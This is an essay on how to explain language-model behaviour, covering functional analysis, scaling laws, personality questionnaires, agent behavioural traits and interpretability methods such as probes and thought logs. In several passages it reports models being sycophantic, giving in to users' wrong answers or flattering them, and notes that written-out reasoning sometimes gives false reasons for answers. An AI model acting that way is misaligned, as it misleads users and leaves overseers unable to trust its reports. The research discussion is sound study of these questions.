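He recommends functional analysis, which explains a capacity by simpler capacities that, exercised in the right order, amount to the original one. An assembly line can build a product because each station can do one simple job and the jobs happen in a certain order. Each of those jobs belongs to a separate part of the line, but a cook's ability to bake a cake breaks down into other abilities of the whole cook. Likewise, someone who multiplies 27 by 32 on paper multiplies 2 by 7, adds 5 and 1, and so on. As far as anyone knows, these aren't abilities of separate parts of the person, so the analysis describes the steps without naming any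 parts.

Some functional analyses explain much more than others. Cummins says that the simpler capacities should be less sophisticated than the original and different in kind from it, so that the way they are organised explains most of the original capacity. Explaining a chatbot's skill at writing persuasive essays by its ability to persuade people would tell us almost nothing. We would learn much more from an explanation that the chatbot lists likely objections, finds evidence against each and puts the strongest evidence first, if that is how it writes them.

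Behaviour can sometimes show whether an analysis is correct. Cummins imagines two multiplying machines that always give the right answer. One uses the method taught in schools, and the other adds a number to itself over and over. The adding machine takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, while the other slows down only when there are more digits, so timing them shows which is which. Someone could build a third machine that uses the school method but delays its answers to match the adding machine's timing. Even then, its behaviour might reveal its method if its timer failed or the numbers got very large.

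Cummins adds that a functional analysis has to end in capacities that the system's make-up can explain. Otherwise, we have no reason to think that the analysis describes how this system works and not just how some possible system could.

### Is a functional analysis an unfinished mechanism?

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that functional analyses are mechanism sketches. A mechanism sketch is a description of a mechanism with gaps in it, marked by empty boxes or by vague words such as "processes". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

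1. Psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis.
2. A simpler capacity helps to explain a larger one only if some component of the system, or some arrangement of components, has it.
3. A functional analysis leaves out the structure of those components.
4. An explanation that leaves out the structure of the components is incomplete.
5. So psychologists' explanations are incomplete mechanistic explanations.

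Piccinini and Craver say the analysis becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone fills in the structure. Psychology would then not offer a separate kind of explanation from neuroscience.

In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Daniel Weiskopf objects that many good models have no such gaps to fill. He discusses Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, which has one store for speech, another for images, and an executive that manages them. Psychologists draw it as boxes joined by arrows. The length of an arrow represents nothing, unlike the width of the gap in a drawing of the junction between two nerve cells, which represents a real distance. Economists similarly explain how a central bank affects lending without asking where its parts are. Piccinini and Craver can reply that a component may be spread out so widely that nobody could describe it neatly. Weiskopf thinks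 this reply takes away most of the meaning of "mechanism", because almost any complex system would then count as one.

He also argues that psychologists can fill real gaps with more psychology, such as an account of how the speech store rehearses a phone number. Requiring them to explain each gap from the level below would start a regress, he says, because that level's explanation would need completing from the next level down. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, replies that the regress never starts, because saying which structure plays a role isn't the same as explaining how the structure works. Knowing the structure also lets people answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. For example, someone who knows which brain tissue stores speech can say what a stroke there would do, which Baddeley's diagram alone doesn't show.

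According to Piccinini and Craver, a psychological analysis must either be a sketch of a mechanism or explain nothing. Rumana reports that Lawrence Shapiro replies in *Mechanism or Bust?* (2017) with an experiment by Saul Sternberg from the 1960s. Sternberg showed people a list of digits, waited, then showed them one more digit and asked whether it had been on the list. People took equally long to answer whether or not it had been. If they had gone through the list and stopped at a match, they would have said "yes" faster, because a list of five digits would have taken three comparisons on average when the digit was there and five when it wasn't. Sternberg concluded that people unconsciously check the whole list every time.

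That conclusion seems to explain why "yes" takes as long as "no". Shapiro doesn't deny that some brain tissue must do the checking, but describing the tissue would add nothing to this explanation. In *A tale of two explanatory styles in cognitive psychology* (2019), he welcomes mechanistic explanation as an advance on deriving events from laws, but maintains that functional analysis is a distinct and legitimate form of explanation.

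Piccinini and Craver's best response is that when two functional analyses predict the same behaviour, behaviour alone can't show which is true. In Sternberg's experiment, for example, a search that compared all the digits at once, but always waited for every comparison to finish, would also take equally long whether or not the target digit was among them. Piccinini and Craver argue that without evidence about components, psychologists can't tell a correct explanation from a model that merely fits the data.

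David Barrett, another critic of their argument, answers that psychologists can have good reason to accept a functional analysis while knowing nothing about the neurons involved. Cummins's multiplying machines support him, because the evidence in that case is the timing of the answers. Evidence for an explanation also need not be part of the explanation. A brain scan might show that Sternberg was right about the checking, but his explanation would still be about checking rather than the brain.

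The main dispute is therefore over step 4. Most people in this debate could accept that something physical carries out each capacity and that functional analyses don't describe it, but they disagree about whether leaving it out makes an explanation incomplete. That depends on the question being asked. An answer to Sternberg's question can be complete without the physical details, but an account of how a particular person's brain does the checking can't. Rumana similarly concludes that the mechanism-sketch argument works for a full explanation of one individual's behaviour, where anything that makes a difference counts. She thinks it fails for types of behaviour that different structures can produce, and for narrow questions about why one thing happened and not another.

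Two further points make the dispute look less important than it did in 2011. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* observes that even if explanations ought to include structure, it doesn't follow that psychologists' explanations are sketches of neural structure. That depends on what psychologists intend when they draw their boxes. De Vivo (2016), in *Reconciling New Mechanism and Psychological Explanation*, argues that psychologists could explain things in their own terms even if their explanations were mechanistic. If De Vivo is right, calling an analysis a sketch doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

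### Barometers and flagpoles

A functional analysis at least describes how a system does something, whereas many theories of whole systems only generalise about what the system does. The most serious objection to these theories is that successfully predicting a system's behaviour is not enough to explain it.

A falling barometer doesn't explain the storm it predicts, because a drop in air pressure helps to cause both. The flagpole example makes a similar point about derivation. If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s on level ground, where

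h = s tan θ

With the sun at 45 degrees, tan θ is 1, so a 10-metre shadow means the pole is 10 metres high. This derivation is valid, but it doesn't explain the pole's height, because the shadow doesn't cause that height. The same equation does explain the shadow's length when we derive it from the pole's height.

The gas law can mislead in the same way. A sealed rigid flask makes a decent thermometer, because anyone who knows p, V and n can work out T. But the warmth of the room explains the pressure in the flask, not the other way round.

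Woodward's interventionist account treats the flagpole and the flask the same way as the barometer, in terms of what an intervention would change. Shading the ground would remove the shadow without changing the pole's height, whereas sawing the pole in half would halve the shadow. Letting gas out of the flask would lower the pressure without cooling the room. In the cylinder, pushing the piston does raise the pressure, and the law describes what other pushes would do. A sudden push would have heated the air from 300 to about 396 kelvin, and the law gives a pressure of 100 × 2 × 396/300, or 264 kilopascals.

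Interventionism appeals to people who want theories of whole systems to count as explanations, because its variables don't have to stand for parts. But it holds that a property of the whole model explains a behaviour only if changing the property would change the behaviour, and accurate prediction alone can't show that.

The requirement is hard to meet for neural networks. Suppose that models with lower loss are better at translation. Developers can't change a model's loss alone. They have to train the model for longer, make it larger or improve its data, and any of these might improve its translations directly. Loss might then be like the barometer reading, a reliable sign of the cause rather than the cause itself. One test would be to bring several models to the same loss by different methods and see whether they translate equally well. Temperature does well on this kind of test, since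 a balloon expands just as much whether a hair dryer or the sun heats it to a given temperature.

It is also hard to change a model's sycophancy without changing its other behavior. When Shapira and colleagues set some weights to zero, sycophancy fell, but so did the models' willingness to accept good corrections. If such a model then became worse at revising an essay, it would be hard to tell which change was the cause.

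### "It flatters because it is sycophantic"

Molière mocked doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep. Cummins thinks that explaining an event by bringing it under a law always amounts to this. The complaint seems to fit the claim that a model flatters users because it is sycophantic. If "sycophantic" means "tends to flatter users", the claim just means that the model flatters users because it tends to flatter them.

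Saying that the model has a tendency to flatter doesn't explain why it flatters people in general. No intervention could change that, because the tendency and the general pattern of flattery are the same thing, so one can't cause the other. The tendency explains a single compliment slightly better, since it suggests that the compliment wasn't a fluke and that the user's essay may not have been any good. Similarly, knowing that opium has a "dormitive virtue", or a power to cause sleep, could help someone who took it and fell asleep at the theatre work out whether the opium or the play was responsible.

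A disposition explains more when people can detect it without relying on the behaviour they want explained. Suppose someone asks why an ink stain came out in the wash, and the answer is that the ink is water-soluble. This rules out the detergent as the cause and predicts that plain water would have worked. Anyone can check by putting a drop of the same ink in a glass of water, without knowing anything about the ink's molecules. Explaining why the ink dissolves would require knowing about them.

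One disposition in Yang and colleagues' study, the inability to reliably solve a puzzle, meets this standard fairly well. Models that couldn't reliably solve a puzzle gave in to the user about ten times as often as models that could. This inability is a property of the whole model, and an experimenter can establish it before any user has pushed an answer, so it doesn't just restate the fact that the model gave in. There is also some evidence that changing it matters, since turning on reasoning eliminated concessions on the hard puzzles in the two models tested. That intervention wasn't perfectly clean, because reasoning may do more than help a model solve puzzles. For example, it may also help the model detect that the user has offered no argument.

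"Sycophantic" could have a similar status if it unified different behaviours. Suppose developers trained a model to stop praising bad poems and found that it had also stopped accepting wrong answers about chemistry. That would be evidence that a single property underlies both habits, and citing the property would then explain something, even if nobody had found it in the weights. If only the poetry reviews changed, "sycophantic" would look more like one word for two habits. The second result seems more likely given Yang and colleagues' conclusion that sycophancy isn't a single property.

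Explaining why a model has such a disposition doesn't always require naming its parts either. Siegel and Craver note that one can explain a kidney's ability to regulate the blood by how its tissues work together, but also by how it developed or how natural selection shaped it. A chatbot's training is the counterpart of the kidney's development. A model might flatter users because its training rewarded answers that people liked. Developers could test this by training two copies that differ only in those rewards and comparing how they behave.

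## How well do theories of whole models predict?

A theory of the whole model can explain a chatbot only if it predicts correctly. Scaling laws predict how well a network will guess text, given its size and the amount of text it learned from. Trait theories describe chatbots in words like "agreeable" or "risk-averse" and predict how they will act. Neither kind of theory describes the network's parts. Scaling laws have the better record by far, but figures OpenAI published in November 2026 show how much can change in ways these laws don't predict.

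### Predicting the loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training a chatbot, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The loss on a test text is the average of this value over every token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

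In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They had trained more than 400 networks, the largest with about 16 billion weights, and found that a short formula fitted the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited training text, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the network's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from the finite amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimated from their experiments.

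They then trained a network called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With their published constants, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. So a much smaller network should have done better with about the same amount of computing, as long as it was trained on more text. This prediction was surprising because developers at the time were mostly making networks bigger. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, scoring 67.5% against 60% on an exam covering 57 subjects. It was over four times larger than any network used to fit the formula, and nobody needed to know what an attention head does in order to make the prediction.

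The constants were wrong, though. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered data points from one of the published graphs, found that the original formula fitted them poorly, and re-estimated its constants.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
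| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss, Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |

The correction barely changed the predicted losses, but it did change the recommended model size. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula put the best size for Chinchilla's budget at about 40 billion weights. The corrected formula puts it at about 73 billion, close to the size they built, which they had chosen with the help of two other methods. A formula can therefore predict outcomes well and still be a poor guide to what would have happened if someone had divided the same compute differently. On Woodward's account, an explanation has to answer such what-if questions. Still, Besiroglu and colleagues found the mistake by refitting a curve, without looking inside any network.

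### The bend of 2026

AI companies rarely publish the losses of their leading models, but *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki, released the company's own record and proposed that developers use the measure to set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since got below 0.8. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's because the test text was OpenAI's own code, which is easier to predict than prose.

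In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew two straight lines through OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Until February 2026, pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

The formula implies a slowdown. With the corrected constants, using ten times Chinchilla's weights and ten times its text, which takes about a hundred times the computing, would lower the loss by 0.088. Another hundredfold increase in computing would lower it by only 0.039. If developers increase their computing at a steady rate, the curve should get flatter every year, but OpenAI's curve got steeper.

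Part of this could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, and its negative logarithm is 240. If the first model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, the average per token is 0.96, and if the second's cuts it into 240, the average is 1.00. The second model would look worse even though both predict the passage equally well. That could hide some progress in 2024, but it wouldn't produce a steep fall in 2026 unless something else about the measurement changed then. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits the test set is small, but doubts that this explains the shape.

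A simpler possibility is that OpenAI suddenly used much more computing. The formula relates loss to size and data, not to time, so a bend in a graph of loss against time doesn't contradict it. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation instead. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then had spare computing to use. gw doesn't claim to know this, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

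Accumulated research changes the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated theirs for one network design and one kind of training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined network designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 to estimate how much computing each improvement saved. At the largest scale they tried, better text accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better designs for a 3.7-fold gain. They couldn't compare losses because the training texts differed, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Their networks were also tiny, trained with tens of thousands of times less computing than Chinchilla. But if anything similar holds at full scale, we shouldn't expect constants estimated in 2022 to describe a model trained in 2026.

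So the background conditions probably changed, and the law may not have failed. Outsiders can't be sure, because they don't know N and D for OpenAI's models. But if the constants can change whenever someone improves the recipe, the law makes risky predictions only while the recipe stays the same.

Within one recipe, those predictions can be very good. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. Someone with a new recipe can do the same by training a series of small networks and fitting the constants again. Given the new models' loss, size and amount of training data, they could also work out afterwards why the 2026 curve bent. If the models lay on the old curve of loss against size and data, OpenAI had used more of both, and if they lay below it, the recipe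 had improved.

Nobody can tell from the formula in advance whether a new training recipe will work. Physicists can explain from what they know about molecules why the ideal gas law fails at high pressure. Researchers have no agreed theory of this kind for loss, so they tend to discover where a scaling law fails by training models that don't fit it. They can still make progress without such a theory. Experimenters carefully measured departures from the simple gas laws before they had a good theory of molecules, though they had to do so one gas at a time.

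### Loss and ability

Most people want to know whether a model can prove theorems or break into computers, rather than the loss itself. To predict this, they need a second generalisation that links loss to ability.

Pretraining loss clearly has some link to capability. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks, and the pretraining loss doesn't reflect this. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The loss given for o3 describes the network before it learned much of what made it useful.

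Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure the result holds for the leading companies' models.

Loss can also break its trend when capability measures do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on such a case, involving the loss of OpenAI's models and two capability indices. METR tentatively suggests that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

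Pretraining loss seems to indicate a model's ability without causing it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example that comes close to proving this. Imagine an extremely capable model altered so that it never writes the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to every token containing a Z, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, one such token in the test text would make its average loss infinite. Yet the change would barely affect what the model could do. Ordinary improvements in loss do tend to come with better abilities, but probably because what the network has learned about the world both lowers the loss and helps it solve problems.

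Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki has now tried in an OpenAI post, which, according to overfeed.news, forecasts further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. But "transformative" is too vague to test, and a forecast that named the abilities would be much more useful.

### Asking chatbots about themselves

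Psychologists often describe people by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They measure these with questionnaires in which people rate statements about themselves. Many researchers have given chatbots the same questionnaires and published the resulting profiles. If a profile describes real traits, it should help predict what the chatbot does.

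Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) checked this in *The Personality Illusion* with 12 chatbots, ranging from a model with 1.5 billion weights to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave each chatbot a Big Five questionnaire and a self-control questionnaire, then tasks adapted from experiments on people. To measure risk-taking, they asked it how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. To measure sycophancy, they asked it to judge a moral dilemma, showed it the dilemma again with a user's opposite opinion, and recorded whether it switched. Other tasks tested for social stereotypes and for whether the chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy. They repeated everything 27 times with varied instructions and settings.

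Earlier research on people suggests which way the link between trait and task should run for most pairs. Agreeable people, for instance, tend to go along with others more. Among the chatbots, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the human direction, where chance would give 50%. Only one model, Qwen3 with 235 billion weights, matched the human pattern clearly more often than chance, at 82%. That may mean bigger models are more coherent, but with twelve models, one could stand out by luck.

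A chatbot's "agreeableness" score might still predict some behaviour that has no human counterpart, and 24% is more than chance alone should produce. Han and colleagues' second experiment is stronger evidence against the questionnaire's predictive value. They instructed the models in several different ways to be agreeable, and the models then rated themselves much more agreeable. But their sycophancy, which those ratings should have predicted, changed little and inconsistently.

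### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, offer a reason why the questionnaires predict so little. They think most of the difference between chatbots' profiles comes from response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, regardless of the question. They tested 56 chatbots with 29 instruments, five for the Big Five personality traits and 24 for attitudes to risk, and compared the chatbots' answers with those of large samples of people.

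Good questionnaires for people already contain a way to detect this. Some items measuring neuroticism are forward-keyed, such as "I worry about things", and others are reverse-keyed, such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who says yes to everything agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent i to item j as

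x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait, b_i is the respondent's bias and ε_ij is noise. The sign k_j is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse one, so the trait pushes the two kinds of answer in opposite directions while the bias pushes both the same way. If F is a respondent's average answer to the forward items and R the average answer to the reverse items, then

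estimated trait = m + (F − R)/2

estimated bias = (F + R)/2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person might average 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse ones, which gives a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. A chatbot that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. On a questionnaire with only forward items, both would score 4 and look equally neurotic.

By the same reasoning, if the respondents in a group differ from one another mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, so the correlation ρ between F and R will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ will be positive. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 chatbots. The share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 9% for the people and 84% for the chatbots. Across all five traits, this share ranged from 9% to 16% for people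 and from 81% to 90% for chatbots.

Bias also made poorly balanced questionnaires look reliable. Psychologists usually trust a scale more when people's answers to its items agree, because that suggests the items measure one thing. On scales with few or no reverse items, the chatbots' answers agreed more than people's did, but on balanced scales the agreement nearly disappeared. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse items had a correlation of −0.95 with how consistent the chatbots looked. The pattern held for tasks as well as questionnaires. For example, if option B is always the riskier of two lotteries, a model that prefers whichever option is labeled B will appear to seek risk.

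More capable models were less biased, but still more biased than the average person. On a common scale, the average bias was 0.48 for models that anyone can download and 0.23 for commercial models such as Claude and GPT-5.4, compared with 0.09 for the average person.

Chatbots may still have traits, because the 81–90% figure concerns differences between models. If every company trained its chatbot to be equally calm, the questionnaire would detect hardly any variation in calmness, even though all the chatbots were calm. Meyer and colleagues also admit that items such as "I like to go to parties" may be the wrong questions to ask a language model. The bias is itself a fairly stable property of a model, though not one the questionnaires were meant to measure. It keeps its direction and strength across similar questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues found it from the outside, by comparing answers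 to opposite questions, but they don't know what causes it. Sycophancy seems an unlikely cause, because many of the models leaned towards "no".

Their result also shows that stability is easy to misread. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian and reported fairly stable profiles, especially on the personality scales. To test stability, they ran each questionnaire repeatedly and varied only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model that answered 4 to everything would get a perfect score on that test. Five of Meyer and colleagues' 56 models gave the same answer to all 300 items on the personality questionnaire.

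### Watching agents work

Researchers can study what a model has done instead of asking it to describe itself. AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps using software tools, leave complete records of their work. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 of these records and analysed a sample of 27,803. The sample covered 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools.

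They defined 318 features without deciding in advance which would matter. Some described actions, such as how often an agent returned to planning after checking its results, and others described wording, such as how often it wrote "we" or "never". Another language model labelled the actions, nearly a million steps in all. Since a model might seem cautious only because people had used it for tasks that call for caution, the researchers estimated the effect of each task and harness and subtracted it. Then they put every feature through three tests:

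1. They split each model's records for a task into random halves and compared the averages. A feature passed if the corrected correlation was at least 0.7, and 179 did.
2. They asked whether models that scored high on one kind of task also scored high on others. The average correlation had to reach 0.3, which left 118 features.
3. They asked how much of the remaining variation lay between models and not between different runs of the same model. At least 10% had to, and 79 features passed all three tests.

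The 79 features clustered into six groups, which Zhao and colleagues named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful models, meaning they wrote what they would do next at nearly every step. GPT-5.1 was the least planful. In one example task, it planned once at the start and then ran long batches of commands.

These traits are more likely to be real than the questionnaire profiles, but the thresholds for passing were low. A correlation of 0.3 means that a model's standing on one kind of task accounts for about 9% of the variation on another. Some of the trait names also overstate what was measured. A "responsible" model is one that writes "we", "please" and "thanks", which is not a good reason to trust it with important tasks.

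More planful models completed more of their tasks, with a correlation of 0.38. Explaining an agent's plans by calling it planful would be circular, but task completion is a separate outcome. Newer models are both more planful and more capable, so planning may not be what helped. An experimenter could test this by making one model plan more and checking whether it succeeds more often.

Zhao and colleagues also compared their six traits with the models' own answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Energetic agents were no more likely than others to describe themselves as extraverts. In people, self-reported traits and behavior usually correlate at about 0.3, which isn't high either but is well above 0.11.

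### What a predicate has to pass

These studies suggest requirements that a term like "agreeable" or "planful" should meet before we use it to explain anything. The first requirement is that the test results stay the same when the questions are reworded. A risk-averse model should avoid the gamble whether it is option A or option B, and reject "I love taking chances" as firmly as it accepts "I play it safe". Repeating the same test doesn't check this. The equivalent check for loss is to measure it again with a different tokenizer or test text. This changes the loss, so comparisons between models are fair only when the tokenizer and text stay fixed.

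The term should also predict behaviour beyond what led people to apply it. For example, "sycophantic" would do this if models that gave in to users about chemistry also praised their bad poems.

Finally, the prediction has to hold in new settings. A theory that works for short conversations may fail when the same model works alone for a day with access to a company's files. Researchers call this kind of difference between test conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift. Nobody can test every setting, but a term that has predicted well across several changes of task and software deserves more trust than one that has not.

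| Predicate | Rewording or re-measuring | New behaviour | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a given loss | Passes if test text and tokenizer stay the same | Passes for the model's state after pretraining | Weak guide to ability once reinforcement learning begins |
| Self-reported Big Five traits | Fail on reversed items | Mostly fail | Personas changed the reports but hardly the behaviour |
| Response bias | Passes within similar questionnaires | Predicts which scales will look reliable | Weaker between questionnaires and tasks |
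| Planful | Passes between random halves of the records; nobody reworded the tasks | Goes with task success, cause unknown | Passes modestly across tasks and harnesses |
| Cannot reliably solve this puzzle | Style of the user's pressure made little difference | Passes: such models gave in about ten times as often | Held across eight models, but only on puzzles |

The last entry, from Yang and colleagues' study of models under pressure from users, is the least like a personality trait because it concerns one model and one puzzle. It also has one of the best records in the table. "Has a given loss" is similarly narrow, since it means little without naming the test text and the stage of training. Broad words borrowed from descriptions of people have done worst so far, perhaps partly because researchers began with questionnaires written for people. Zhao and colleagues started from what agents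 do and named the traits afterwards. Their six traits are modest, but most held up when the researchers repeated the analysis leaving out each kind of task in turn.

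## Must a model's beliefs and goals match something inside it?

Calling a chatbot agreeable or inclined to plan describes its general style. Saying that it believes the museum is closed, or wants to win a chess game, also specifies what the belief or desire is about. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it will rain today. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition, as when a farmer hopes that it will rain and a bride fears that it will.

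Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that understanding an AI system requires knowing both the propositions it represents and its attitudes toward them. A system that believes banks often deny loans to some group is very different from one whose goal is to deny that group loans. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, since "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "don't kill humans".

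Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have beliefs and desires. Interpretationists, such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour. Someone who walks to the fridge might want milk and believe there is milk in it, or want beer and believe there is beer in it, so an interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together, from a good deal of behaviour. Representationalists, such as Fodor and Dretske, hold that believing something requires an inner state that represents it and plays the right causal role, for example by combining with desires to produce action. Block's conversation machine talks just as someone with beliefs would, which gives an interpretationist some reason to credit it with beliefs. A representationalist would probably disagree, because the machine contains only a list of stored replies.

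A representationalist has to look inside a model to find out what it believes, but an interpretationist doesn't. This dispute differs slightly from the one between ontological and methodological naturalists, because Shapiro would leave the matter to successful science, which might turn out to need inner representations.

### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined trying to work out what a man called Karl believes and wants from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but Chalmers points out that researchers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network. He proposes using them to build a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess player, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making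 that move. No log could be complete, because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. One solution is to log only the attitudes active at the time, which would be in the network's activations, and leave out those stored in its weights.

Filling in the log requires a rule for getting from activations to content. According to Chalmers, most theories of content rely on information (what tends to set off a pattern of activations), use (what the pattern goes on to affect) or both. Information and use are also two of Harding's three conditions for representation.

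He considers four existing methods. One of them, causal tracing, relies on use. Researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scramble the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer answers "Paris". They then use patching to find where restoring the original activations brings "Paris" back. They can alter the weights there to make the model answer "Rome", and it will also advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the researchers had changed an odd sort of belief. The method also handles only one fact at a time, and researchers have to choose it in advance.

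Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, rely mainly on the information those activations carry. One team combined probes for names and for countries with another that detects which name goes with which country, and could read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." But to train a probe, someone must already know which propositions are true, which is easy in an invented miniature world and hard elsewhere. Training a probe for goals is harder still, because nobody has an independent list of a model's goals to train on.

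Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing in advance what to look for. Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and when researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. However, most of the interpretable features stand for concepts, so a log that lists "Australia" and "hot" doesn't show whether the model believes Australia is hot or hopes it is.

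The reasoning a model writes out before answering is in whole sentences, so it needs no decoding. But it sometimes includes false reasons for the answer, and it leaves a lot out. Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades.

He doesn't think the project has to wait until people agree on whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70 without having beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, and he would count such states as generalised propositional attitudes. He grants that a description of the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better than its attitudes do, but he thinks attitudes are still worth citing because they give reasons for what the system did and capture generalisations that the algorithm would obscure.

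### Can a probe tell what a model takes to be true?

A log of beliefs would be much easier to keep if models marked the statements they took to be true. Researchers have looked for such a mark in the form of a direction in a model's activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested how general these directions are in four open models of 2 to 9 billion weights. They gave a model a statement, recorded the activations h at the final full stop in one layer, and subtracted the average μ over all the training statements. Then they trained a probe w to estimate the probability that the statement was true:

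P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The probe rates a statement as more likely to be true the further its activations lie along the direction w. Poulis and colleagues scored each probe by AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

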